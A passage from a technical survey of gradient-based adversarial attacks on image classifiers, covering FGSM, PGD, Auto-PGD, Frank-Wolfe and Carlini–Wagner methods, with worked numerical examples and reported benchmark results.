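Neither the surface nor the traveler can include an acceptance test, so they cannot represent random search. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that an attacker without gradients could approximate the model's derivatives, but this would cover only some black-box attacks.

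### How six choices make 576 attacks

Every surface starts from the Jacobian, a table of derivatives with one row for each class and one column for each input value. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it has 10 × 3,072 entries, and each entry is the rate at which one logit changes with one value in the image. An attack that uses the gradient of a loss needs one weighted combination of the rows, which takes a single backward pass. DeepFool and other attacks that use the full Jacobian need about one backward pass per class.

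Sheatsley and colleagues then allow six choices:

1. **Loss (4 options):** cross-entropy, Carlini–Wagner loss, DLR loss or "identity loss", which is simply the logit of the correct class.
2. **Saliency map (3 options):** a rule for combining the rows of the Jacobian into one direction. The Jacobian map favours values that affect the correct class and the other classes in opposite ways. The DeepFool map points towards the nearest class boundary, treating the network as linear. The identity map leaves the gradient unchanged.
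3. **Norm (3 options):** ℓ∞ keeps only the sign of each entry, ℓ2 divides the gradient by its length, and ℓ0 keeps only the sign of the largest entry. A gradient of (3, 4) becomes (1, 1), (0.6, 0.8) or (0, 1).
4. **Optimiser (4 options):** plain gradient steps (SGD), Adam, the momentum method from APGD or the backward-stepping method from FAB. Adam adapts the step size for each value separately. FAB's method pulls a misclassified image back towards the original.
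5. **Random start (2 options):** on or off.
6. **Change of variables (2 options):** on or off. When it is on, the attack optimises a variable w and sets the image to ½(tanh(w) + 1). Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel automatically stays between 0 and 1.

There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 combinations, or 192 for each norm. Eight of them are known attacks, and the other 568 were new. Among the eight, the basic iterative method (BIM) repeats small fast-gradient-sign steps, and PGD does the same from a random start. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) makes large changes to a few values. APGD appears twice, once with each of the losses that AutoAttack uses.

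| Attack | Loss | Saliency map | Norm | Optimiser | Random start | Change of variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Cross-entropy | Identity | ℓ∞ | SGD | No | No |
| PGD | Cross-entropy | Identity | ℓ∞ | SGD | Yes | No |
| APGD-CE | Cross-entropy | Identity | ℓ∞ | Momentum | Yes | No |
| APGD-DLR | DLR | Identity | ℓ∞ | Momentum | Yes | No |
| JSMA | Identity | Jacobian | ℓ0 | SGD | No | No |
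| DeepFool | Identity | DeepFool | ℓ2 | SGD | No | No |
| FAB | Identity | DeepFool | ℓ2 | Backward-stepping | No | No |
| Carlini–Wagner | Carlini–Wagner | Identity | ℓ2 | Adam | No | Yes |

Each of the first three attacks differs from the one below it in a single choice, and DeepFool differs from FAB only in its optimiser, which makes controlled comparisons possible. If PGD beats BIM in this framework, the random start must be responsible, whereas a gap between two separately written programs might also come from different step sizes or stopping rules.

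The table also shows that the known attacks cover few of the possible combinations. For example, only one of the eight uses Adam, and the same attack is the only one that uses the change of variables. Comparing the eight therefore could not separate the effect of Adam from that of the change of variables.

However, some of the new combinations make little sense. For example, a random start changes nearly every value in the image, so under ℓ0 it uses up most of the budget before the attack takes its first step.

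### The losses and the scale of the logits

Most recent attacks use one of three losses, according to Cinà and colleagues: cross-entropy, a difference of logits or the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced DLR along with APGD and AutoAttack. With logits z and correct class y, the losses are:

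- **Cross-entropy:** −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)
- **Margin loss:** max over i ≠ y of zᵢ, minus z_y
- **DLR loss:** −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. An attacker tries to increase all three losses. The margin loss is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. DLR divides the margin loss by z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎, which keeps DLR between −1 and 0 while the predicted label is correct.

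In the earlier horse example, the attack changed the logits from (2.0, 1.0, 0.1) to (1.2, 1.5, 0.1). Cross-entropy rose from 0.42 to 0.99, the margin loss from −1.0 to 0.3, and DLR from −0.53 to 0.21. Only the signs of the margin loss and DLR indicate that the predicted label has changed.

The name "Carlini–Wagner loss" is ambiguous. Croce and Hein use it for the margin loss alone, while Sheatsley and colleagues use it for ‖δ‖p^p + c · max(margin, 0), which the attacker minimises. This second version includes the size of the perturbation, and its margin term stays at zero once the label is wrong.

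The losses also respond differently to the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number never changes the label, so it should not make a model any harder to fool. But it does change the gradient of cross-entropy, which is

∇ₓ(cross-entropy) = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ.

For logits of (2, 1, 0), with the first class correct, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights on the three logit gradients are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, which give the attacker a useful direction. If the model multiplies its logits by 200, they become (400, 200, 0). The probability of the second class is then about e^−200, or 10^−87, and the third is smaller still. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10^−45, so the computer rounds both probabilities to zero. It rounds the first to exactly 1, so p_y − 1 is also zero.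 The computed gradient is therefore zero, and an attack that follows it doesn't change the image.

DLR is unaffected, because the factor of 200 cancels:

−(2 − 1) / (2 − 0) = −(400 − 200) / (400 − 0) = −0.5.

The margin loss falls from −1 to −200, and its gradient becomes 200 times larger. This doesn't hurt an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient or divides the gradient by its length, although Croce and Hein point out that an extreme enough scale could in principle defeat the margin loss too. Sheatsley and colleagues' version of the Carlini–Wagner loss is more sensitive to scale. While the image is still classified correctly, multiplying the logits by 200 has the same effect as multiplying c by 200, so the attack puts much less weight on keeping the perturbation small.

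Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model, which seemed robust to PGD mainly because its cross-entropy gradients had rounded to zero.

### Parts that change when they move

Sheatsley and colleagues had to alter some parts to make them interchangeable. Unlike the original map in JSMA, their Jacobian map ignores the target class and the direction of the change. The original attack also selected pixels in pairs and set them fully on or off, while theirs selects single values and skips those already at their limit. They report that their version is at least as effective as the original, and often more so. The results labeled "JSMA" in their study are therefore for this modified version.

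The original Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the best c for each image. Sheatsley and colleagues considered this search too computationally demanding for a study that also measured computing time, so they fixed c at 1. They also set one of FAB's parameters to zero, so its normal update no longer pulls towards the original image, but FAB still takes a backward step after a misclassification.

They may have changed DeepFool more than they intended. They describe its saliency map as identical to the original, and the map does include the estimated distance to the boundary. But their formula for the ℓ2 norm then divides the result by its length, which removes that distance. Unless their code treats DeepFool as an exception, their version takes steps of a fixed size, whereas the original adjusts each step to the remaining distance.

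Norms are less interchangeable than the six choices suggest. Carlini and Wagner designed separate attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and DeepFool also has variants for other norms. Sheatsley and colleagues left these variants out so that all attacks under one norm would behave alike. Replacing ℓ2 with ℓ∞ in the Carlini–Wagner row therefore gives one of the 568 new attacks, which Sheatsley and colleagues identify only by number. A poor result for this attack would not show that Carlini and Wagner's own ℓ∞ attack is weak.

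DLR caused a different problem because it needs a third-largest logit, and some of the seven datasets in the study have fewer than three classes. Sheatsley and colleagues used the second-largest logit instead for those datasets. With two classes, this makes the numerator and denominator the same size, so the loss is −1 whenever the label is correct and 1 whenever it is wrong. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction for changing the input. The three image datasets have ten classes each and are unaffected.

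Where an attack is divided also affects which attacks can be described by their parts. Sheatsley and colleagues treat APGD's optimiser as one part, although it combines momentum with a rule for reducing the step size. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) counts the optimiser and step size as separate parts of PGD, alongside the starting point and the loss. The attack in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) keeps APGD's step-size rule but chooses its directions differently, so describing it requires the finer division, and it is not among Sheatsley and colleagues' 576 attacks.

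Other changes necessarily affect more than one part. *MOS-Attack* (2025) builds on APGD but optimises a set of adversarial examples together, which required a new objective, update rule and projection.

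## Gradient steps within a fixed budget

A fixed-budget attack divides ε among thousands of pixel values. For small changes, the gradient and the norm determine the best division. As the attacked image moves away from the original, the gradient changes, and the division computed at the original becomes less reliable. Most attacks in this family differ in how they account for this change.

### The best step under each norm

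Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ.

The product g · δ multiplies each change by its gradient entry and adds up the results. The attacker wants to make it as large as possible with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε. By Hölder's inequality, it cannot exceed ε‖g‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, derive the step that reaches this limit. Written for an attacker who is raising the loss, it is

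δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)) / (Σⱼ |gⱼ|^(p/(p−1)))^(1/p).

Three cases matter in practice:

- **ℓ∞:** Every value has its own allowance of ε, and using less of one leaves no more for another. The attacker therefore shifts every value by the full ε, in the direction of its gradient's sign.
- **ℓ2:** The values share one budget, and the cost of a change grows with its square. The best split is proportional to the gradient, so δ = εg/‖g‖₂.
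- **ℓ1:** The values share one budget, and every unit of change costs the same. The attacker spends all of it on the value with the largest absolute gradient.

As an example, a linear model with two classes and four pixels has the score w · x, with w = (0.8, −0.4, 0.2, 0.2), and labels an image correctly when the score is positive. The image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a score of 0.4, which the attacker must reduce to zero or below. If the loss is the negative of the score, then g = −w, and the best step of size ε lowers the score by ε‖w‖q.

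| Norm | Fall in score for a step of size ε | Smallest size that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2)ε = 1.6ε | 0.25 |
| ℓ2 | √0.88 ε ≈ 0.938ε | 0.426 |
| ℓ1 | 0.8ε | 0.5 |

The formula does not cover ℓ0, but here one pixel is enough. Lowering the first pixel from 0.5 to 0 removes exactly 0.4, while no other pixel could remove more than 0.2 alone.

All three steps bring the score to zero, and the next table measures each of them in all four norms.

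| Step | Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient | (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Normalised gradient | (−0.364, 0.182, −0.091, −0.091) | 4 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Single coordinate | (−0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each step is the smallest when measured in the norm used to derive it, and the steps' order by size under ℓ1 is the reverse of their order under ℓ∞.

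### Taking the whole step at once

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the ℓ∞ step once, at full size. For a two-class linear model, this is the best possible attack. Using cross-entropy instead of the negative score would only rescale the gradient, leaving its signs unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

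One-step versions also exist for other norms. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists "Fast Gradient L2", which uses the normalised gradient, and "Fast Gradient L∞", which divides the gradient by its largest absolute entry. The second is not the best ℓ∞ step, despite its name. In the four-pixel example with ε = 0.25, it gives (−0.25, 0.125, −0.0625, −0.0625), which is within the budget but lowers the score by only 0.275 because three of the pixels change by less than 0.25.

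Because a neural network is not linear, a single gradient step can easily go wrong. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined piecewise linear networks and found that an original image and its FGSM version lay on different linear pieces. The network was also significantly less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The paper presents this as a refutation of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples. For an attacker, the exactness of the linear approximation matters less than whether following it still increases the loss after a full step of ε.

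Suppose the four-pixel model has one bend. When the first pixel falls below 0.25, its weight changes from 0.8 to −2, so darkening it further raises the score again. With ε = 0.3, FGSM moves this pixel to 0.2, past the bend, and the score stays positive, at 0.06. Stopping the pixel at 0.25 would have lowered the score to −0.04 and produced a wrong label.

### Many smaller steps

The basic iterative method recomputes the gradient after every small step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced it as a simple extension of FGSM:

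x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))).

Here clip is the ℓ∞ projection. "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" set α to 1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255 and used the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which is 10 steps for ε = 8. This rule of thumb gave the image enough steps to reach the edge of the budget while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

On the bent model, four steps of 0.075 lower the first pixel to 0.425, 0.35, 0.275 and then 0.2. The gradient then changes sign, so the fifth step raises the pixel back to 0.275. By then the other three pixels have reached their limits, so the score is −0.02 and the attack succeeds where FGSM failed.

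Kurakin and colleagues compared the two methods on Inception v3, an image network, using all 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest budget, but accuracy barely fell further until ε reached 32. The iterative method produced better adversarial images at budgets below 48. At larger budgets it stopped improving, while FGSM eventually drove accuracy almost to zero by adding so much noise that people could not recognise the pictures either.

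"Adversarial examples in the physical world" reports that many of the mistakes caused by untargeted attacks were uninteresting, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. Its targeted attack steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so a dog can be classified as an aeroplane. This attack made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

### Random starts

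The basic iterative method always starts at the original image, so repeating it gives the same result, even if that result is a poor local maximum of the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry and colleagues use it, starts at a random point within the budget, so an attacker can restart it many times and keep any run that succeeds.

Results for a model adversarially trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, show what the extra computation achieves. The model classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly, and ε was 0.3.

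| Attack | Steps | Starts | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Restarts helped more than longer runs, but they also took more gradient steps. Twenty starts of 40 steps take 800 steps, eight times as many as a single run of 100.

The difference between one-step and multi-step attacks is greater for models trained against FGSM. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, these models learned to resist the narrow set of images FGSM produces but had no robustness to PGD.

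The name "projected gradient descent" is a little misleading because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the textbook method adds the gradient itself, while the ℓ∞ attack adds its sign. Gradients near a correctly classified image tend to be small, so the textbook method needs a large step size to make progress. It then soon reaches the edge of the budget and gets stuck. Taking the sign makes the step length independent of the gradient's length.

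### Auto-PGD and the step size

PGD still needs a step size, and a bad one can make it fail. On the bent model, a step of 0.15 makes the first pixel alternate between 0.35 and 0.2. Once the other pixels reach their limits, the score alternates between 0.04 and 0.06 and never becomes negative.

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to remove this choice. They identified three weaknesses in PGD: its step size is fixed, its updates don't depend on how many iterations are available, and it doesn't adjust when progress stops. Auto-PGD makes four changes to PGD.

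With **momentum**, each move combines 75% of the new projected step with 25% of the previous move. When successive steps point in opposite directions, they partly cancel. On the bent model, the first pixel has just moved by −0.15 and the new step is +0.15, so the pixel moves by 0.75 × 0.15 − 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.075. That takes it to 0.275 and gives a score of −0.02.

The attack checks its progress at set checkpoints, which become more frequent towards the end of the run. In a run of 100 iterations, they fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The checkpoints scale with the length of the run, so a longer run explores for longer before it narrows its search.

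Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε. Under ℓ∞, this is enough to cross the allowed range, so the first step reaches a corner of it from any starting point. At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. To avoid getting stuck in a cycle, it also halves the step size if it did not change it at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.

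**Return to the best point.** After halving the step size, the attack continues from the image with the highest loss so far. Small steps search only a small area, and the area around this image is the most promising. On the bent model, PGD's best image has the first pixel at 0.35 and a score of 0.04. Reducing the step size from 0.15 to 0.075 and taking one step from there moves that pixel to 0.275, which would solve the problem even without momentum.

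Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. The exceptions were mostly models with obscured gradients, where PGD did best with a large fixed step of 2ε.

The average improvement was small, though. With cross-entropy, robust accuracy was 54.84% under the version of PGD that was most often the strongest and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Switching that version of PGD to the margin loss lowered robust accuracy to 50.42%, about five times the reduction from the automatic step size. Auto-PGD's practical advantage is that it doesn't need tuning for each new model.

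The targeted variant runs Auto-PGD once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-10, these are all the wrong classes. The attack succeeds if any run produces a wrong label. An untargeted attack may keep moving toward whichever wrong class is currently closest, even if another would be easier to reach within the budget.

In 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, the targeted variant gave lower robust accuracy than untargeted Auto-PGD with the same kind of loss. The largest difference was 12.5 percentage points. On MNIST, it did worse on six of nine models. The comparison favours the targeted variant somewhat, because it had nine runs per image, compared with five for the untargeted attack.

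### Frank-Wolfe attacks

PGD steps outside the budget and then projects the image back. The Frank-Wolfe method, which dates from 1956, never leaves the budget. Each iteration has two parts:

1. Find the allowed image v that would be best if the loss were linear. Under ℓ∞, v is the original image plus ε times the sign of the current gradient.
2. Move part of the way there: x ← (1 − γ)x + γv, with γ between 0 and 1.

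When p ≥ 1, any point on a straight line between two allowed images is also allowed, so the attack needs no projection. With a single iteration and γ = 1, the attack is FGSM. The computation needed for the first part grows only in proportion to the number of pixel values, according to the survey *Frank-Wolfe and friends* (2021).

On the original four-pixel model without the bend, Frank-Wolfe with ε = 0.3 and γ = 0.5 lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.16, 0.04 and then −0.02. At that point, the largest change to any pixel is 0.2625. PGD with a step of 0.15 succeeds one iteration sooner, but by then it has moved every pixel by the full 0.3. Frank-Wolfe tends to stay away from the edge of the budget because each step covers only part of the remaining distance to v.

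Chen and colleagues added momentum to the Frank-Wolfe method and tested it with targeted ℓ∞ attacks on 250 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05. FGSM succeeded on 1.2% of the images, while PGD and Frank-Wolfe succeeded on all of them. PGD needed 8.7 iterations on average and its largest pixel change averaged 0.049, compared with 4.8 iterations and 0.019 for Frank-Wolfe. On MNIST the pixel changes were much closer, at 0.277 for PGD and 0.256 for Frank-Wolfe.

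Both attacks had a perfect success rate, so these results do not show that Frank-Wolfe is stronger within a fixed budget. The smaller distances would matter in a comparison of minimum-norm attacks, but neither method is designed to minimise distance. PGD could also stop closer to the original if it took smaller steps and ended as soon as the label changed.

Frank-Wolfe has a clearer advantage under ℓ1. Projection only requires clipping the perturbation under ℓ∞ or shortening it under ℓ2, but it is more complicated under ℓ1. The Frank-Wolfe step only has to find the largest gradient entry, and the perturbation stays sparse because each iteration adds at most one new pixel value. *SAIF* (2022), a later sparse attack, uses Frank-Wolfe partly for this reason.

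### Frank-Wolfe against PGD under ℓ1

*Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, December 2025) compares PGD with three versions of Frank-Wolfe: the basic method, one with momentum and one with "away steps". The away-steps version keeps track of the single-value changes that make up the perturbation and can reduce the least useful one. The paper tests the attacks on a logistic regression model for MNIST, and on ResNet-56 (a convolutional network) and a Vision Transformer for CIFAR-10, using 10,000 test images from each dataset.

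The table gives their results for ResNet-56 after ten iterations, with an ℓ1 budget of 64/255. The model's accuracy without an attack was 94.37%.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Average number of values changed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.19% | 2,957 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 92.08% | 2.78 |
| Frank-Wolfe with momentum | 92.13% | 2.01 |
| Frank-Wolfe with away steps | 92.10% | 2.79 |

Basic Frank-Wolfe was about 100 times faster than PGD. On the logistic regression model with a budget of 0.5, one iteration of basic Frank-Wolfe reduced accuracy from 92.68% to 87.22%, while one iteration of PGD reduced it only to 92.64%.

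PGD's poor result may have more to do with the direction of its steps than with the projection. It changed nearly all of the 3,072 values, so it must have spread a total change of 0.25 thinly. In the four-pixel example, an ℓ1 budget of 0.25 lowers the score by 0.2 if the attacker changes only the first pixel, but by only 0.1 if the attacker changes all four equally. A version of PGD that used the best ℓ1 step might have done much better.

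The ℓ1 budget was also tiny. The customary ℓ1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12, nearly 50 times as large. None of the ℓ1 attacks on ResNet-56 reduced accuracy by more than about 2.3 points. Korotkova and Katrutsa include FGSM for reference, and it reduced the same model's accuracy to 20.9%, but its ℓ∞ budget of 64/255 let it change every value by as much as the other attacks could change all the values combined.

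The results for the Vision Transformer are less reliable. After five iterations at the largest budget, its accuracy was 97.21% under basic Frank-Wolfe and 97.28% under PGD, the same as without an attack. The ten-iteration row for basic Frank-Wolfe shows 92.08%, but all the accuracies and the number of changed values in that row match those for ResNet-56, so the row is probably a copying error.

Korotkova and Katrutsa suggest that the advanced versions did slightly worse because their perturbations were too sparse. This explanation fits the momentum version, which changed fewer values than the basic one, but not the away-steps version, which changed just as many on ResNet-56. On logistic regression, one iteration of the away-steps version left accuracy at 90.23%, compared with 87.22% for the basic method, although both changed exactly one pixel. On ResNet-56, the three versions differ by at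 most five images out of 10,000, a difference so small that it hardly needs an explanation.

### What these attacks assume

All of these attacks need a gradient that points towards a wrong label. This is easy to overlook when an attack uses only the gradient's sign, because a meaningless gradient then produces a step just as long as a useful one.

Fixed-budget attacks need a budget in advance, so a single run does not measure the distance to the decision boundary. Cinà and colleagues therefore ran them at a series of budgets to find the smallest at which each attack succeeded. With this search, Auto-PGD was competitive with attacks designed to minimise distance.

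Finally, the loss has to rise as the image gets closer to being misclassified. In an extreme case from Croce and Hein's tests, Auto-PGD left a CIFAR-10 model with 89.48% accuracy when it maximised cross-entropy, but only 0.49% when it maximised DLR. The DLR attack had five starts instead of one, but this could hardly explain such a large difference.

### Is PGD the strongest first-order attack?

A first-order attack uses the loss and its gradient, but no information about how the gradient changes. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no such attack would find significantly better local maxima than PGD. They had started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at perturbations about as far apart as random points, but with nearly the same loss. They acknowledged that much higher maxima might exist, but thought that first-order methods would have trouble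 finding them.

The conjecture has held up fairly well for cross-entropy on adversarially trained models. Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 model had 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Croce and Hein reduced this to 44.75% with Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and to 44.28% with the targeted variant. (They list the earlier figure as 47.04%, which makes the improvement look larger.)

The claim is wrong about first-order attacks in general. The attack that reduced the model's accuracy from 89.48% to 0.49% used only gradients, but of a different loss. Sheatsley and colleagues ranked 192 ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST by the budget needed to bring accuracy below 1%, and 48 of them ranked above PGD. PGD needed a budget of 0.29, and the best attack needed 0.22. The basic iterative method needed 0.28, so the random start did not help PGD there.

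Mądry and colleagues also expected that a model robust to PGD would resist every kind of attack then in use. Their MNIST model nearly met this expectation. Its accuracy was 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack and 90.57% under both cross-entropy and targeted Auto-PGD, which had fewer runs. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, reduced it to 88.56%.

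## Optimising for the smallest perturbation

In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) explain why the minimum-norm problem is harder than the fixed-budget one. A fixed-budget attack can enforce its constraint by projection, but a minimum-norm attack has to satisfy a condition on the label, and there is no simple formula for the nearest image that a neural network labels differently.

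Gradient descent also cannot use the label, because it is a step function. The toy classifier from earlier computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8 and outputs "horse" when it is positive. The label is the same at a score of 0.7 as at 0.001, and changes only when the score reaches zero. Its gradient is therefore zero on both sides of the boundary and undefined on it. Gradient descent would minimise only the distance, which would leave the image unchanged.

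Some attacks replace the condition on the predicted label with a smooth penalty. Others keep that condition as a yes-or-no test and use the result to adjust either the perturbation budget or the weight of the penalty.

### Replacing the label with a penalty

Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the cross-entropy for the target label, using a version of L-BFGS that keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. L-BFGS estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients, which helps it choose better steps. The weight c determines whether the result has the target label, so the attack repeats the whole optimisation for different values of c. In their version, c multiplies the distance. Carlini and Wagner later moved it to the loss, as in the examples below:

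minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ).

Cross-entropy makes the result sensitive to c. Suppose the toy classifier's score is the logit for "horse", the logit for "cat" is always zero, and the attacker's target is "cat". The boundary is 0.14 from the original image. With c = 0.112, the exact minimum lies on the boundary. With c = 0.1, it falls short of the boundary and the label is still "horse". With c = 0.2, it is 0.208 from the original image, about 50% farther than necessary.

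Carlini and Wagner use a margin term instead, f = max(max over i ≠ t of zᵢ − z_t, −κ), where t is the target label. When κ is zero, this term stops changing at the boundary, so going further only adds distance. On the toy classifier, the exact minimum is at a distance of 2.5c when c is below 0.056, and at exactly 0.14 for every larger c.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses in targeted attacks on MNIST digits. With randomly chosen targets, the margin loss and cross-entropy both succeeded on every image, at average ℓ2 distances of 3.47 and 4.35 respectively. Three other losses, based on probabilities, succeeded on only 44% to 55% of images.

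Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that some losses, including cross-entropy, have a tiny gradient near the original image and a much larger one near the boundary, so no single c suits the whole path. This makes sense for losses that use the target's probability directly, because their gradients shrink with that probability, but it does not fit the usual cross-entropy for a target class. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan et al., 2020) shows that the gradient of this cross-entropy is close to the full difference between two logit gradients while the model is confident in another class, and vanishes once the model is confident in the target.

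An attacker who wants a confident mistake sets κ above zero, so that the margin loss keeps supplying a gradient until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ. Increasing κ also increases the distance. *Towards Leveraging the Information of Gradients in Optimization-based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) reports that raising κ from 0 to 25 on CIFAR-10 increased the average ℓ2 distance from 1.88 to 2.10 when the attack tried six values of c, and from 2.46 to 3.53 when it tried three.

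The tanh change of variables lets Carlini and Wagner use optimisers that cannot enforce limits on pixel values themselves. They chose Adam, which in their tests found solutions as good as those from plain gradient descent, but much faster. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients. Clipping a pixel after a step changes the image but not those averages, which can disrupt the next step. If the clipping is done inside the objective instead, a value far past the limit has zero gradient and can get stuck there. In their tests, however, clipping after each step did about as well as the change of variables, with average distances of 3.41 and 3.47 respectively.

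### One binary search over c

Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that works. The pseudocode in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* starts from a chosen value, has a flag for doubling it, and keeps the closest successful image. The table shows such a search on the toy classifier, starting at 0.01 and running for nine steps, both common settings. The search doubles c until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halves the interval between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded. It assumes an exact solver and counts a tie as a success.

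| Search | c | Distance moved | Score | Result | Range left for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.575 | Failure | Above 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Failure | Above 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Failure | Above 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0 | Success | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0 | Success | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.075 | Failure | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.055 | 0.1375 | 0.0125 | Failure | 0.055 to 0.06 |
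| 8 | 0.0575 | 0.14 | 0 | Success | 0.055 to 0.0575 |
| 9 | 0.05625 | 0.14 | 0 | Success | 0.055 to 0.05625 |

Each row is a complete optimisation. At 10,000 steps per row and two queries per step, the nine rows would take 180,000 queries if none stopped early.

The fourth search finds the closest image, and the other five only narrow the range for c. These later searches are more useful on a real network, where the solver is not exact. A large c makes the first steps follow the loss almost regardless of distance, so the attack may settle at a more distant part of the boundary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. Choosing the smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best distance for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%.

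The right c varies greatly between images. For a linear model, the threshold is 2r/‖g‖₂, where r is the distance to the boundary and g is the gradient of the margin, so it is higher for images that are harder to attack. Rony and colleagues found that the best values on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and that adversarially trained models often needed higher values.

The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests fixing c to save time. Sheatsley and colleagues fix it at 1, which would be too low for some of those MNIST images and much higher than necessary for others.

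Zhang and colleagues measured how a shorter search affects the distance on ImageNet, allowing at most 100 steps for each value of c. The average distance fell from 4.98 with one value to 3.03 with three, 1.81 with six and 1.50 with ten. They were introducing a competing attack and had tuned this one mainly for a high success rate, so a different tuning might have given smaller distances, but the downward trend is clear.

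### Other norms and the elastic net

The squared ℓ2 distance has a smooth gradient, but the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the ℓ∞ penalty reduces only the first, and the second can grow until it becomes the larger. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent got stuck oscillating in this way. Their ℓ∞ attack instead penalises every change larger than a threshold τ, and lowers τ by 10% whenever all the changes are below it. Their ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel whose change contributes least to the result.

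For ℓ1, *EAD* (2017) introduced the elastic-net attack. It borrows a penalty from statistics that combines ℓ1 with squared ℓ2:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂².

The ℓ1 term pulls every change towards zero with the same force, however small the change. Plain gradient descent tends to jump back and forth across zero, so EAD uses the FISTA algorithm, which adds a step that shrinks each change by a fixed amount and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.05, changes of (0.30, 0.12, −0.03) become (0.25, 0.07, 0). The resulting perturbation therefore has many exact zeros.

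EAD keeps the outer search over c. Its decision rule selects the closest adversarial image, measured by either the ℓ1 distance or the combined penalty. The ℓ1 distance is the better choice for comparing ℓ1 attacks, since the combined penalty can select an image that does not have the smallest ℓ1 distance.

### Moving the budget instead

The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) of Rony and colleagues has no penalty on distance. It runs a fixed-budget attack whose budget changes after every step:

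- εₖ = (1 − γ)εₖ₋₁ if the current image is adversarial;
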